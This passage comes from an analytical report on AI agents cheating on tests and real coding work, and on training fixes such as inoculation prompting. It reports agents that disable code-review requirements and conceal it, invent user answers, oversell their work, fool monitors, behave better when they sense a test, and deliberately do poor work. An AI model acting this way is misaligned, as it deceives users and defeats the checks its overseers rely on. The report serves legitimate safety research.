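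Another approach is to train models to disclose their cheating. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights July 25* summarises a 2025 method called verbalization fine-tuning, which trains a model to acknowledge in its reasoning when it is exploiting a reward. It cut undetected exploitation from 88% to 6%. The method makes cheating easier to catch but does not itself stop it, and if a developer then penalised the admissions, undetected cheating would presumably return.

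### Whether "know" is the right word

One objection is that saying a model "knows" or "admits" something reads too much into its text. Models learn from human writing, in which people often say that something is out of scope and do it anyway. A model could produce the same words even if they had no connection to what it chose to do. Newport's point that written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer supports this objection. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) makes the same point in its title, although it also calls the chain of thought a boon for safety researchers.

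Critics have also complained that researchers produce the misconduct they report. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* discusses a well-known experiment in which Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a user's affair to avoid being shut down. Most of the coverage failed to stress that researchers had repeatedly tried to get this result. That criticism of the coverage is fair, but it applies much less to the cases here, because AISI did not prompt its models to cheat and OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face.

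Saying that an agent "knows" a rule can imply conscious awareness, and none of this evidence settles whether agents have that. In a weaker sense, an agent knows a rule if it has information about the rule and can use it to decide what to do. The vetoed email is evidence of this second kind of knowledge, because the agent read the objection and changed its plan. A statement that an agent writes and then ignores is weaker evidence, since it might only be a habit of style.

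An experiment could test for such a habit by keeping the task the same and changing only the rule, so that one version allows agents to look up answers online and the other forbids it. An agent that writes "this is forbidden" in both versions is repeating a phrase. If it writes this only in the second, it has understood the rule, and if it also looks up fewer answers there, the rule affects its behavior. METR's prompt experiment tested only the effect on behavior, and it used very general requests.

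Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking. The company trained probes, small classifiers that read this activity, to detect the signal. Such a signal could reveal cheats that the model never writes about. But it might track something that merely tends to accompany cheating, such as an unusual route to the answer. If the signal shows that the model knows it is cheating, even in the weaker sense of "know", it should be stronger when an action is forbidden than when the same action is allowed. Researchers could then suppress the signal and see whether the agent behaves differently, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5's representation of its grader.

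A model's internal activity can also suggest reasoning that doesn't appear in its chain of thought. *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning* describes a finding from Anthropic's safety document for that model. A tool that translates internal activity into words produced phrases about what the grader was likely to check, but the written reasoning contained nothing about this. The translation may be inaccurate, so this is less direct evidence than a written admission. But it fits OpenAI's concern that models' reasoning about feedback and oversight may not stay legible in the chain of thought as training continues.

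An evaluator deciding whether to rewrite the rules or ask for a different model needs only the weaker sense of knowing. For the AISI runs in which models called their cheating acceptable, an evaluator could easily check by adding a sentence that forbids the exact action and running the task again. Misunderstanding would be a plausible explanation if the cheating stopped, but if it continued, a clearer rule would not be enough.

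## Whether cheating carries over from tests to real work

Cheating on a benchmark makes the result unreliable, but cheating in real work can do more harm to the people who rely on agents. Benchmark cheating could carry over to real work in two ways. An agent might take the same shortcuts there, such as disabling a failing test instead of fixing the code. Or a model that has learned to cheat might misbehave more broadly, deceiving people or doing damage in situations unrelated to tests. The evidence about shortcuts comes from records of real use, while the evidence about broader misbehavior comes mostly from experiments.

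### Shortcuts in real coding sessions

Some ways of cheating on benchmarks aren't possible in real work. NIST points out that an agent repairing real software can't look ahead and copy someone else's fix for the same problem. But real projects have tests and reviews, which an agent can weaken. Some work is also set up like a benchmark. *Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) studies users who supervise a coding agent mainly by asking it to keep raising a score, while the agent's workspace contains the file used to calculate that score, including the answers.

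The most direct evidence is *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which the research group Transluce published in August 2026. Transluce searched about 8,600 real coding sessions for two behaviours. In overselling, the agent tells the user that its work is more complete, or better checked, than the record supports. In monitor evasion, the agent weakens a check on its own work without the user's permission. Somewhat more than half of the sessions came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and the rest from Transluce's own use of coding agents.

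A language model, Claude Opus 5, judged the sessions against a detailed rubric. It marked a case as severe if the misconduct was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going into production.

| Behaviour | SWE-chat, all cases | SWE-chat, severe | Transluce's sessions, all cases | Transluce's sessions, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 0.1% |
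| Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes a severe case in a project that required an approving review before anyone could merge code into its main version. The agent switched off the requirement, merged its own code and switched the requirement back on. It told the user only that the automatic tests had passed and that it was merging. In another severe case, an agent was supposed to interview a user about a planned product, but its tool for asking questions was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent invented a choice for the user each time, then saved the decisions in a file that other agents would treat as final. The user noticed, so this case did little harm despite being severe.

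The totals include much milder conduct. An agent counts as evading a check even if it tells the user or later restores the check. One worked example is an agent that skipped a project's routine automatic checks on a change that a person would still review, as many human programmers do. The severe rates are more informative because the rubric requires strong evidence for severe cases and the judge must resolve doubts in the agent's favour. But Transluce compared the judge's verdicts with only a small set of human-labelled transcripts, and found lies by omission hard to detect.

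Rogero cites the study as evidence that cheating is not limited to tests. The claim holds for monitor evasion, which includes deleting failing tests and loosening their conditions, as agents do on benchmarks. The agents' reasoning also resembles that in the benchmark cases. One agent noted that the user had explicitly asked for a certain workflow, decided that a small fix didn't need it, and skipped it. When a program stopped another agent from making changes itself, the agent deleted the program's trigger.

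However, the study doesn't show that these agents learned their shortcuts from badly graded training tasks. Transluce attributes the severe cases of evasion mostly to overeagerness, which a model could also have learned from hurried human programmers. But quirks that training rewards by accident can clearly reach the public. Rogero recounts how OpenAI trained a "nerdy" personality with a reward that happened to favour mentions of goblins, after which several versions of ChatGPT kept bringing them up.

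### What the sample can represent

The SWE-chat dataset consists of sessions from developers who install a recording tool and let it publish their work with a coding agent. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes these developers as early adopters who may not be typical. The dataset covers only programming on public projects, so it can't show how agents behave on a company's private code or in other kinds of work.

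The study also covers mainly one model, Claude Opus 4.6, which accounts for 3,741 of the 4,788 public sessions (78%) that Transluce judged for overselling. Other Claude models account for most of the rest. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about OpenAI's models, including those that attacked Hugging Face.

A single user accounts for 41 of the roughly 95 severe cases of monitor evasion. Transluce suggests that this user's projects had unusually explicit rules about code review, so agents had more rules to break. The other cases amount to about 1.1% of all sessions. But many sessions had no check to evade, so the rate among those that did must be higher than the overall 1.9%. If half of all sessions had a check, for instance, the rate among them would be 3.8%.

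Monitor evasion was about twenty times as common in the public sessions as in Transluce's own. The two sets of sessions may have differed in their models, tasks and instructions, and the data can't separate these causes. The difficulty of the work probably matters. Ryan Greenblatt, whose Redwood Research post *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* inspired the study, says he often leaves agents to work alone for long periods on hard tasks whose results are difficult to check. He thinks this makes misconduct more common and more visible. If he is right, average rates will understate the problem for people who use agents as he does.

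Opus 4.6's results also show that a single test predicts behaviour at work poorly. The model tried to cheat in most of its attempts at the early version of MirrorCode, but its score hardly changed when Cursor closed the leaks in a coding benchmark. In the public sessions, it weakened a check 16% of the time. These figures measure different things, but a customer who had seen only the MirrorCode result could easily have expected far more trouble in those sessions, and one who had seen only the Cursor result could easily have expected far less.

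### From reward hacking to other misconduct

Researchers considered the possibility of wider misconduct well before the 2026 cases. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), which Wilson lists in his show notes, examined whether small faults such as flattering the user can lead to deception.

A year later, researchers discovered a more general effect called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, although none of this was in its training examples.

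Insecure code is an artificial example, since no developer would deliberately train a product to write it. Reward hacking is more realistic because it arises in ordinary training. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which looked for the same effect there. The experiment had three stages:

1. Models learned to reward hack during reinforcement learning in a set-up like the one Anthropic uses for its products. They wrote out their reasoning before each answer, and the software removed it before grading.
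2. The researchers tested the models for other misconduct, in chats, in scenarios where the model acted as an agent, and in realistic sessions with the company's coding tool, Claude Code.
3. They then gave the models standard safety training, which used human preferences about chat responses, and tested them again.

According to Rogero's summary, learning to reward hack drastically increased deception, interference with monitors and sabotage of safety research. Dubiński and colleagues report that the safety training eliminated misconduct in chat-like tests but left up to 70% of it in some of the agent tests. A developer who tested only in chats would have concluded that the problem was gone.

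MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that this happens because models learn from human writing, where cheating tends to go together with other bad behaviour. On this account, training that strengthens cheating also strengthens the sort of character who cheats, which makes other bad behaviour more likely.

### Inoculation prompting

If the association is the problem, a developer can try to break it without stopping the cheating. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction during training that permits or even requests the unwanted behaviour, then leaves it out when people use the model. For example, the developer might tell a coding model that exploiting the tests is fine for this task. The model may still learn to exploit them, but as something it was allowed to do.

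In MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment, this reduced the wider misconduct by 75–90%, and Anthropic has started to use the method in training Claude.

A simple calculation shows why permission might matter so much. Imagine someone trying to judge an assistant's character from one hack. Suppose a bad assistant hacks 90% of the time and a good one 1% of the time. Seeing a hack then multiplies the odds that the assistant is bad by

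0.9 ÷ 0.01 = 90.

An observer who began with a 1% suspicion that the assistant was bad would raise it to about 48% after seeing it hack. If the instructions allow hacking, though, a good assistant might hack 60% of the time, compared with 90% for a bad one. The odds then rise only by a factor of 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, which brings the suspicion to about 1.5%. These numbers are invented, and training doesn't literally calculate odds, but it may shift a model's character in a similar way.

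The analogy also suggests that the method should work badly when the behaviour is so harmful that a good assistant would refuse even with permission, because a model that does it still looks bad. Dubiński and colleagues similarly propose that inoculation is less effective the more strongly a model already associates the behaviour with misalignment. They consider reward hacking less inherently harmful than the behaviours in their own experiments, which may be one reason Anthropic's results were better.

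A less reassuring explanation is that the model may learn to misbehave whenever something like the inoculation prompt is present. If so, the misconduct remains, but ordinary tests don't reveal it.

### Misconduct that returns with the right prompt

Dubiński and colleagues found a good deal of evidence for this explanation. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Tested without that instruction, the model behaved much better than one trained on the same code without inoculation. But when the researchers tested it with a harmless instruction, such as "You are a direct, honest assistant", the misconduct came back. Harmless instructions had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code.

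Another experiment trained models on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with about 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the models gave Hitler's name as their own 31% of the time when a question came in the same format as those answers. The researchers then trained ten models under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of them gave Hitler's name at most 1% of the time when questioned without the instruction. With the instruction, the rate was close to 100%, far worse than without inoculation. Even telling a model never to adopt unexpected characters brought the name back in many cases.

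*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation for such odd triggers. A prompt brings back more of the suppressed behaviour when the model's internal activity just before responding is closer to its activity under the inoculation prompt. Developers might be able to use this to search for triggers they would not have guessed.

The weakness may be smaller in Anthropic's kind of training, where a model writes out its reasoning and learns from its own attempts. Dubiński and colleagues mostly trained models on finished answers from another source. They tested each difference separately, on models that had learned to give false answers to trivia questions. The rates below are for the exact inoculation prompt, the strongest trigger.

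| Model and training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, another model's answers | 21.6% |
| GPT-4.1, its own answers | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, another model's answers without reasoning | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, another model's answers with reasoning | 3.1% |

Both changes reduced the effect, but neither removed it. The two DeepSeek rows also differ in other ways. When the researchers generated answers with reasoning and then deleted the reasoning before training, the rate had already fallen to 6.3%. None of these experiments used reinforcement learning, so they can't show how large the gap is in Claude.

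For a coding agent, the most worrying trigger would be a prompt that users write without realizing its effect. Users rarely tell an assistant to be evil, but an impatient programmer might well say that any trick is fine as long as the tests pass. That instruction closely resembles an inoculation prompt for reward hacking. It is worth testing whether it brings back anything worse than the trick itself in released models.

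### Good behaviour can spread too

If bad habits can spread from one kind of task to another, good habits might too. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Teaching Claude Why*, mainly on Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model. They used fictional scenarios that tempt an agent to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table gives the average rate of misconduct after different kinds of extra training.

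| Extra training | Misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the agent behaves well (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which the agent also explains its values (about 30 million tokens) | about 3% |
| More of the same (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | about 1% |

The last result is the most striking because in the advice data the user has the dilemma, and the model only talks about it and has no tools. Training on this data still worked as well as 28 times as much training on scenarios that resembled the test, and the resulting model also did best on a separate, broader assessment of its behaviour. Training on test-like scenarios can improve the test score without improving behaviour much elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but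 it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

Explanations seem to matter more than examples of good conduct. When the researchers skipped the step where Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution (the company's statement of how Claude should behave), misconduct rose from about 1% to 19%. In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19%.

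These results concern fictional dilemmas, so they don't show that such training stops an agent from tampering with tests, and there is some evidence that it doesn't. Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods, along with other changes, have substantially improved Claude's alignment since Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6, a later model, still tried to cheat on tests, and it weakened checks in real projects.

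Seven months after that study, Lindsey (2026), from the same company, gave a gloomier assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the obvious kind of training generalised badly, but Lindsey's assessment suggests that their better methods have not solved the problem in practice.

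### Models trained to cheat and released models

How far these experiments apply to the cases of 2026 depends on how closely the released models resemble the experimental ones. Experimental models that learned to cheat went on to sabotage safety research. Released models also cheat on tests, so if the two groups are similar enough, released models might do the same when more is at stake.

Some experiments deliberately bear little resemblance to how released models are trained. Anthropic's *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (2026) describes a model that its developers set out to make misaligned. Such models are useful for studying what misalignment would look like and whether anyone would notice it, but they are poor evidence of how common it is. MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment is closer to real conditions, but developers of released models also try to remove loopholes from training,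 inoculate against the effects of those that remain, and add safety training that covers agents as well as chats.

Cheating is also a small part of released models' training, which is large and mostly harmless. That may limit the damage without preventing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

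Kutasov and colleagues studied one released family directly, asking why Claude 4 models blackmailed people in tests and whether the habit had spread from training meant to improve the models' abilities. They concluded that it had not, partly because misconduct fell during reinforcement learning. They mostly blame safety training that consisted almost entirely of chats, which left the models unprepared to work as agents. This is evidence against the idea that reward hacking made Claude malicious, but it covers only one kind of misconduct in one company's models, and the company conducted the study itself.

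A few days after the November 2025 experiment appeared, Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers behind it, still called most current models "pretty well aligned", though he remained very worried about future ones (evhub, 2025, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*). That description has since become harder to defend. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud in high-stakes experimental scenarios, without having been specially trained to misbehave.

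In the real incidents, agents seem to have carried over a habit of getting a task done by any available means, rather than general malice. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the summer's incidents involving Claude partly to poor security, and partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit the same description.

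But these incidents can't rule out a broader problem that appears only in certain contexts. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits can catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly. A model that misbehaves only when a prompt resembles the leaky tasks it trained on would be harder to catch. Researchers could look for one by adapting Dubiński and colleagues' method. They could take questions unrelated to programming, such as ones about money or relationships, and put them to a released model in the format of a coding task with a grader. A model that had learned only to take shortcuts should answer normally, whereas one with a broader problem might give answers like those the fishing trip brought out.

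## Whether newer models cheat less

On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety and security of AI models, launched a public tracker of its results on 17 benchmarks. One benchmark measures how often 20 models cheat, and the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated far less than most of the others. This is encouraging, but the rate depends heavily on the task, and earlier studies conflict on whether more capable models cheat more or less.

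### Gray Swan's comparison of 20 models

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches its goal in a way that undermines the goal, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of ready-made program files that several teams share. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. That is closer to the misconduct Transluce found in real coding sessions than to looking up test answers.

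Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. The table combines its figures for the GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 models with those Faisal reports for the others.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
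| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. Four open-weight models scored between 16.6% and 44.1%.

Small differences in the table mean little. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and its upper end is just below Gemini 4 Neon's rate. The averages also hide how the cheating is spread across scenarios. Each scenario contributes at most 4 percentage points, so a model that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, about the same as the two newest Claude models. A model that cheated occasionally in many scenarios could get the same score. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, which should help distinguish these patterns.

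The best evidence of progress is the drop in cheating from 14.1% for Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5, because these are successive models in one line. Google's Gemini 4 models, at 8.0% to 19.5%, also cheated much less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. But "Flash" is Google's name for its faster, cheaper models, so these models differ in size as well as age. Newer models also don't always cheat less. Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated more often than Opus 5, though Gray Swan published its report on Hydrogen in November and Transluce was already using Opus 5 in August.

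Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests and keeps editorial control over them, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article. The company also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, joined the board of OpenAI in 2024, and OpenAI's models take the first four places. None of this shows that the results are biased, but outsiders can't easily check the scenarios because Gray Swan keeps them private so that they don't end up in training data.

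### Why studies of capability disagree

Newer models are usually more capable, so capability might explain the trend. Rogero calls the evidence mixed and cites three studies that each seem to give a different answer. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different things.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took tasks from SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and changed the tests to contradict the written descriptions. In one task, the correct answer is 2 but the altered test expects 3. The instructions told agents to follow the description, to leave the tests alone, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent that follows these instructions can't pass, so any pass counts as cheating and no one has to judge the agent's intentions.

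GPT-5 did best on the original tasks and cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks that had one altered test. More capable models generally cheated more. The main exception was the Claude family, in which Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. Some of the cheats took skill. When two tests required the same value to equal two different pieces of text, GPT-5 put the value in an object that counted as equal to any text, so both tests passed.

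Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, found the opposite trend. Their agents had to write 30 programs from scratch, from a small data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests of each feature on its own. Hidden tests then checked whether the same features worked together, as the description required. The measure of reward hacking is the gap

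Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

Almost every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but weaker models failed more of the hidden ones, so the gap between their visible and hidden scores was larger. The gap also grew with the size of the program. Among the worst tenth of runs, it rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code.

Much of this gap isn't cheating in the usual sense. One agent built a database that passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because it had written the features separately and they could not share information. Zhao and colleagues say this agent was not deliberately reward hacking, and they found that deliberate exploits were rare. Their results mostly show that stronger models write better software. That trend is loose, since Anthropic's coding agent still had gaps of 43 to 48 points when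 running Opus 4.6, a fairly strong model.

In one SpecBench run, an agent using OpenAI's Codex had to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. This fake compiler passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software managing the run selected the fake because it scored higher on the visible tests. A developer's method of picking among attempts can therefore favour cheating even if the agent cheats only once.

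Cursor's study measured how far scores fell when it closed the leaks. Opus 4.8 lost far more than Opus 4.6, as described earlier, but the drop did not grow in OpenAI's newer models. According to Hyrax (2026), a software company that summarised Cursor's figures, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 each lost one point on SWE-bench Pro, and no GPT model lost more than 6.6 points. A small drop is weak evidence of honesty, though, because a strong agent may copy fixes it could have worked out itself.

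A simple model explains how capability can push the rate in both directions. Suppose an agent first tries to do a task honestly and succeeds with probability *h*. If it fails, it is willing to cheat with probability *w*, and it is able to make the cheat work with probability *a*. The chance of a successful cheat is then

(1 − *h*) × *w* × *a*.

A more capable model has a higher *h*, which reduces cheating, and a higher *a*, which increases it. The numbers below are invented.

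| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Honest success, *h* | 30% | 80% |
| Willingness to cheat, *w* | 50% | 50% |
| Ability to cheat, *a* | 40% | 90% |
| Cheating on ordinary tasks | 14% | 9% |
| Cheating on impossible tasks, where *h* is 0 | 20% | 45% |

The two models are equally willing to cheat, but the stronger one looks better on ordinary tasks and much worse on impossible ones. ImpossibleBench tends to make strong models look bad because it removes the benefit of a higher *h*, while SpecBench tends to make them look good because it mainly measures honest ability. This mathematical model leaves out agents that look for an answer before trying the task, as many did in Cursor's study.

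*w* matters most for judging whether a model is trustworthy, but Gray Swan's rates don't isolate it. Opus 5.5 may be less willing to cheat than Opus 5, or it may just be better at finishing the scenarios honestly. Running both models on impossible tasks would help separate these explanations, because if Opus 5.5 still cheated much less, greater honest ability could not be the reason.

OpenAI's models also don't seem to follow a steady trend. GPT-5.5's score dropped little in Cursor's study, but GPT-5.6 Sol then cheated more than any public model METR had evaluated on the same harness. Constantin reports that all five models AISI tested in July tried to cheat. A few months later, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test. These tests differ too much to measure any improvement, but they make it unlikely that cheating simply rises or falls as models improve.

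### How the set-up changes the rate

The same model can cheat on most tasks in one setting and almost none in another. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks that Zhong and colleagues had altered in the same way. There, the model had no tools and could only submit code, which gave it fewer ways to cheat.

Harder tasks can lead to more cheating or less. In Thaman's benchmark, models cheated more on harder tasks, but in ImpossibleBench, Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the impossible versions of easier tasks. The two results are compatible. Thaman made the honest work longer without changing the shortcuts, which lowers *h*. In ImpossibleBench, honest success is impossible anyway, so a harder original task mainly makes cheating harder, because the agent must understand more of the code even to cheat.

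Instructions also had a much larger effect than in METR's experiment, where asking a model not to cheat barely helped. On one set of LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest, which told it to stop and point out any flawed test. The strict prompt lowered o3's rate from over 85% to 33%. It may work better because it gives the agent an acceptable alternative to passing the tests. On the SWE-bench tasks, though, a stricter prompt lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

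Zhong and colleagues then let agents end a SWE-bench task by submitting a phrase that asked for human help. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, and performance on the original tasks dropped only slightly. The option reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1. These results support letting agents report failure, at least for some models. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to almost zero, but it also lowered honest performance.

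The amount of cheating also depends on the harness. Endor Labs, a software security company, found 38 confirmed cases of cheating by Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and 29 in Cursor. Claude Sonnet 5 had 8 cases in Claude Code and 17 in Cursor, though 8 of those 17 were answers recalled from training, which involve no forbidden action by the agent. Neither harness had fewer cases for both models, so a buyer would need to test the combination they plan to use.

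Seeing a teammate cheat can change the rate even more. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. The agents shared a record of their team's submissions. Among agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the checker had accepted. Most agents still copied the cheat when it was marked as rejected.

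The effect also carried over to new work. When Vaid gave agents a new problem and an empty record, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose earlier record had been empty. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Because these experiments were controlled, they are stronger evidence than Google DeepMind's mathematics run that cheating spreads by example. They also suggest that a low cheating rate for an agent working alone may be a poor predictor of how the same model behaves in a large group.

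### From 0.8% to ordinary work

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, asks whether Gray Swan's results mean the end of reward hacking. Even the best rate is too high for that if it applies to everyday tasks. If an agent cheats on 0.8% of tasks and the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one cheat in 1,000 tasks is

1 − 0.992^1000 ≈ 99.97%.

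The expected number of cheats is eight. The chance of at least one cheat passes 50% after 87 tasks, or after 17 at the 4.1% rate of the two newest Claude models. A company that runs thousands of agents should therefore expect some cheating even from the best model in the table.

But the rate probably doesn't apply to everyday tasks. Gray Swan's scenarios are meant to reveal cheating, and much ordinary work offers no useful shortcut. If only 1% of a company's tasks are as tempting as the scenarios, and the agent never cheats on the rest, the chance of at least one cheat in 1,000 tasks falls to about 8%. An accurate correction requires knowing how often real tasks are this tempting, which presumably varies a lot between companies.

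It is also doubtful that instances of cheating are independent of one another. If a model cheats only in one kind of situation, how much cheating a company sees will depend on how often its work involves that situation. A model that cheated 20% of the time in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would get an overall score of 0.8%, but a company whose work resembled that scenario would see a rate of 20%.

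Agents may also cheat more in real work than in the tests, because real work can involve longer tasks, vaguer instructions or groups of agents that read each other's work. Gray Swan's ranking is therefore more useful than its percentages. A customer whose main concern is cheating has good reason to prefer GPT-6.2 Astra to Gemini 3.8 Flash, but can't use the percentages to predict how often either will cheat. The order can change for other risks. Google's newest Gemini models, for example, were among the best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

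### Cheats that the judge misses

A low rate may also mean that the cheating has become harder to detect. Zhong and colleagues could measure detection rates because every pass on their tasks was a cheat. Claude-based monitors that read the transcripts caught 86–89% of cheats on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42–65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 had to replace some outdated settings. It instead wrote code that preferred them, as the altered test required, and the monitor accepted its claim that this was for backward compatibility.

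Missed cheats could easily change the order of models with similar cheating rates, but they can't explain the whole spread. If a judge caught only half of GPT-6.2 Astra's cheats, its true rate would be 1.6%, still far below Gemini 3.8 Flash's 62.8%. For the two rates to be equal, the judge would have to miss almost 99% of Astra's cheats while catching all of Gemini's.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in command-line tasks so that software, rather than a judge, can detect when an agent takes one. This gives a reliable count for the planted shortcuts, but a capable agent might avoid them and find one the designers didn't anticipate, which the software wouldn't count.

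### Models that recognise a test

Cursor notes that as models get stronger, they can sometimes infer that they are being evaluated, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This can raise the cheating rate, as it did on BrowseComp, where Claude Opus 4.6 guessed that it was facing a test question and looked for the answers. On a test of honesty, it could lower the rate, because a model that suspects it is being checked for cheating has a reason to behave well.

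The second effect could make a score look much better than it should. Suppose a model recognises the test in 90% of runs and never cheats in those. If its overall rate is 0.8%, it cheats in 8% of the remaining runs, ten times the published figure. The 8% rate would be the relevant one in real work. This is only an illustration, and Gray Swan's results alone can't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra behaves this way.

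Keeping the scenarios private prevents a model from recognising them from training, but it may still notice that a scenario is artificial, for instance because a shortcut is suspiciously convenient. Evaluators could compare runs in which the model's reasoning mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, though this would miss any recognition that the model doesn't write down. Records of real work are a better check, so it would be useful to repeat Transluce's study with GPT-6.2 Astra and Opus 5.5. If the models that do well on Gray Swan's test also weaken fewer checks in real projects, evaluation awareness is probably not the main reason for their results on the test.

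### Poor work without cheating

An agent can also fail its users by secretly doing worse work than it could, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did when it spoiled an experiment it objected to. A test that counts cheating may not detect this if the agent takes no shortcut. An agent that quietly gives up may even get a better cheating score than one that keeps trying and eventually takes a shortcut. Evaluators can reduce this problem by also reporting how often agents finish the work honestly, as Thaman's benchmark does. A low completion rate would not show whether an agent was unwilling or unable to do the work, but comparing it with the agent's completion rate on equally hard tasks it has no reason to object to would help distinguish the two.
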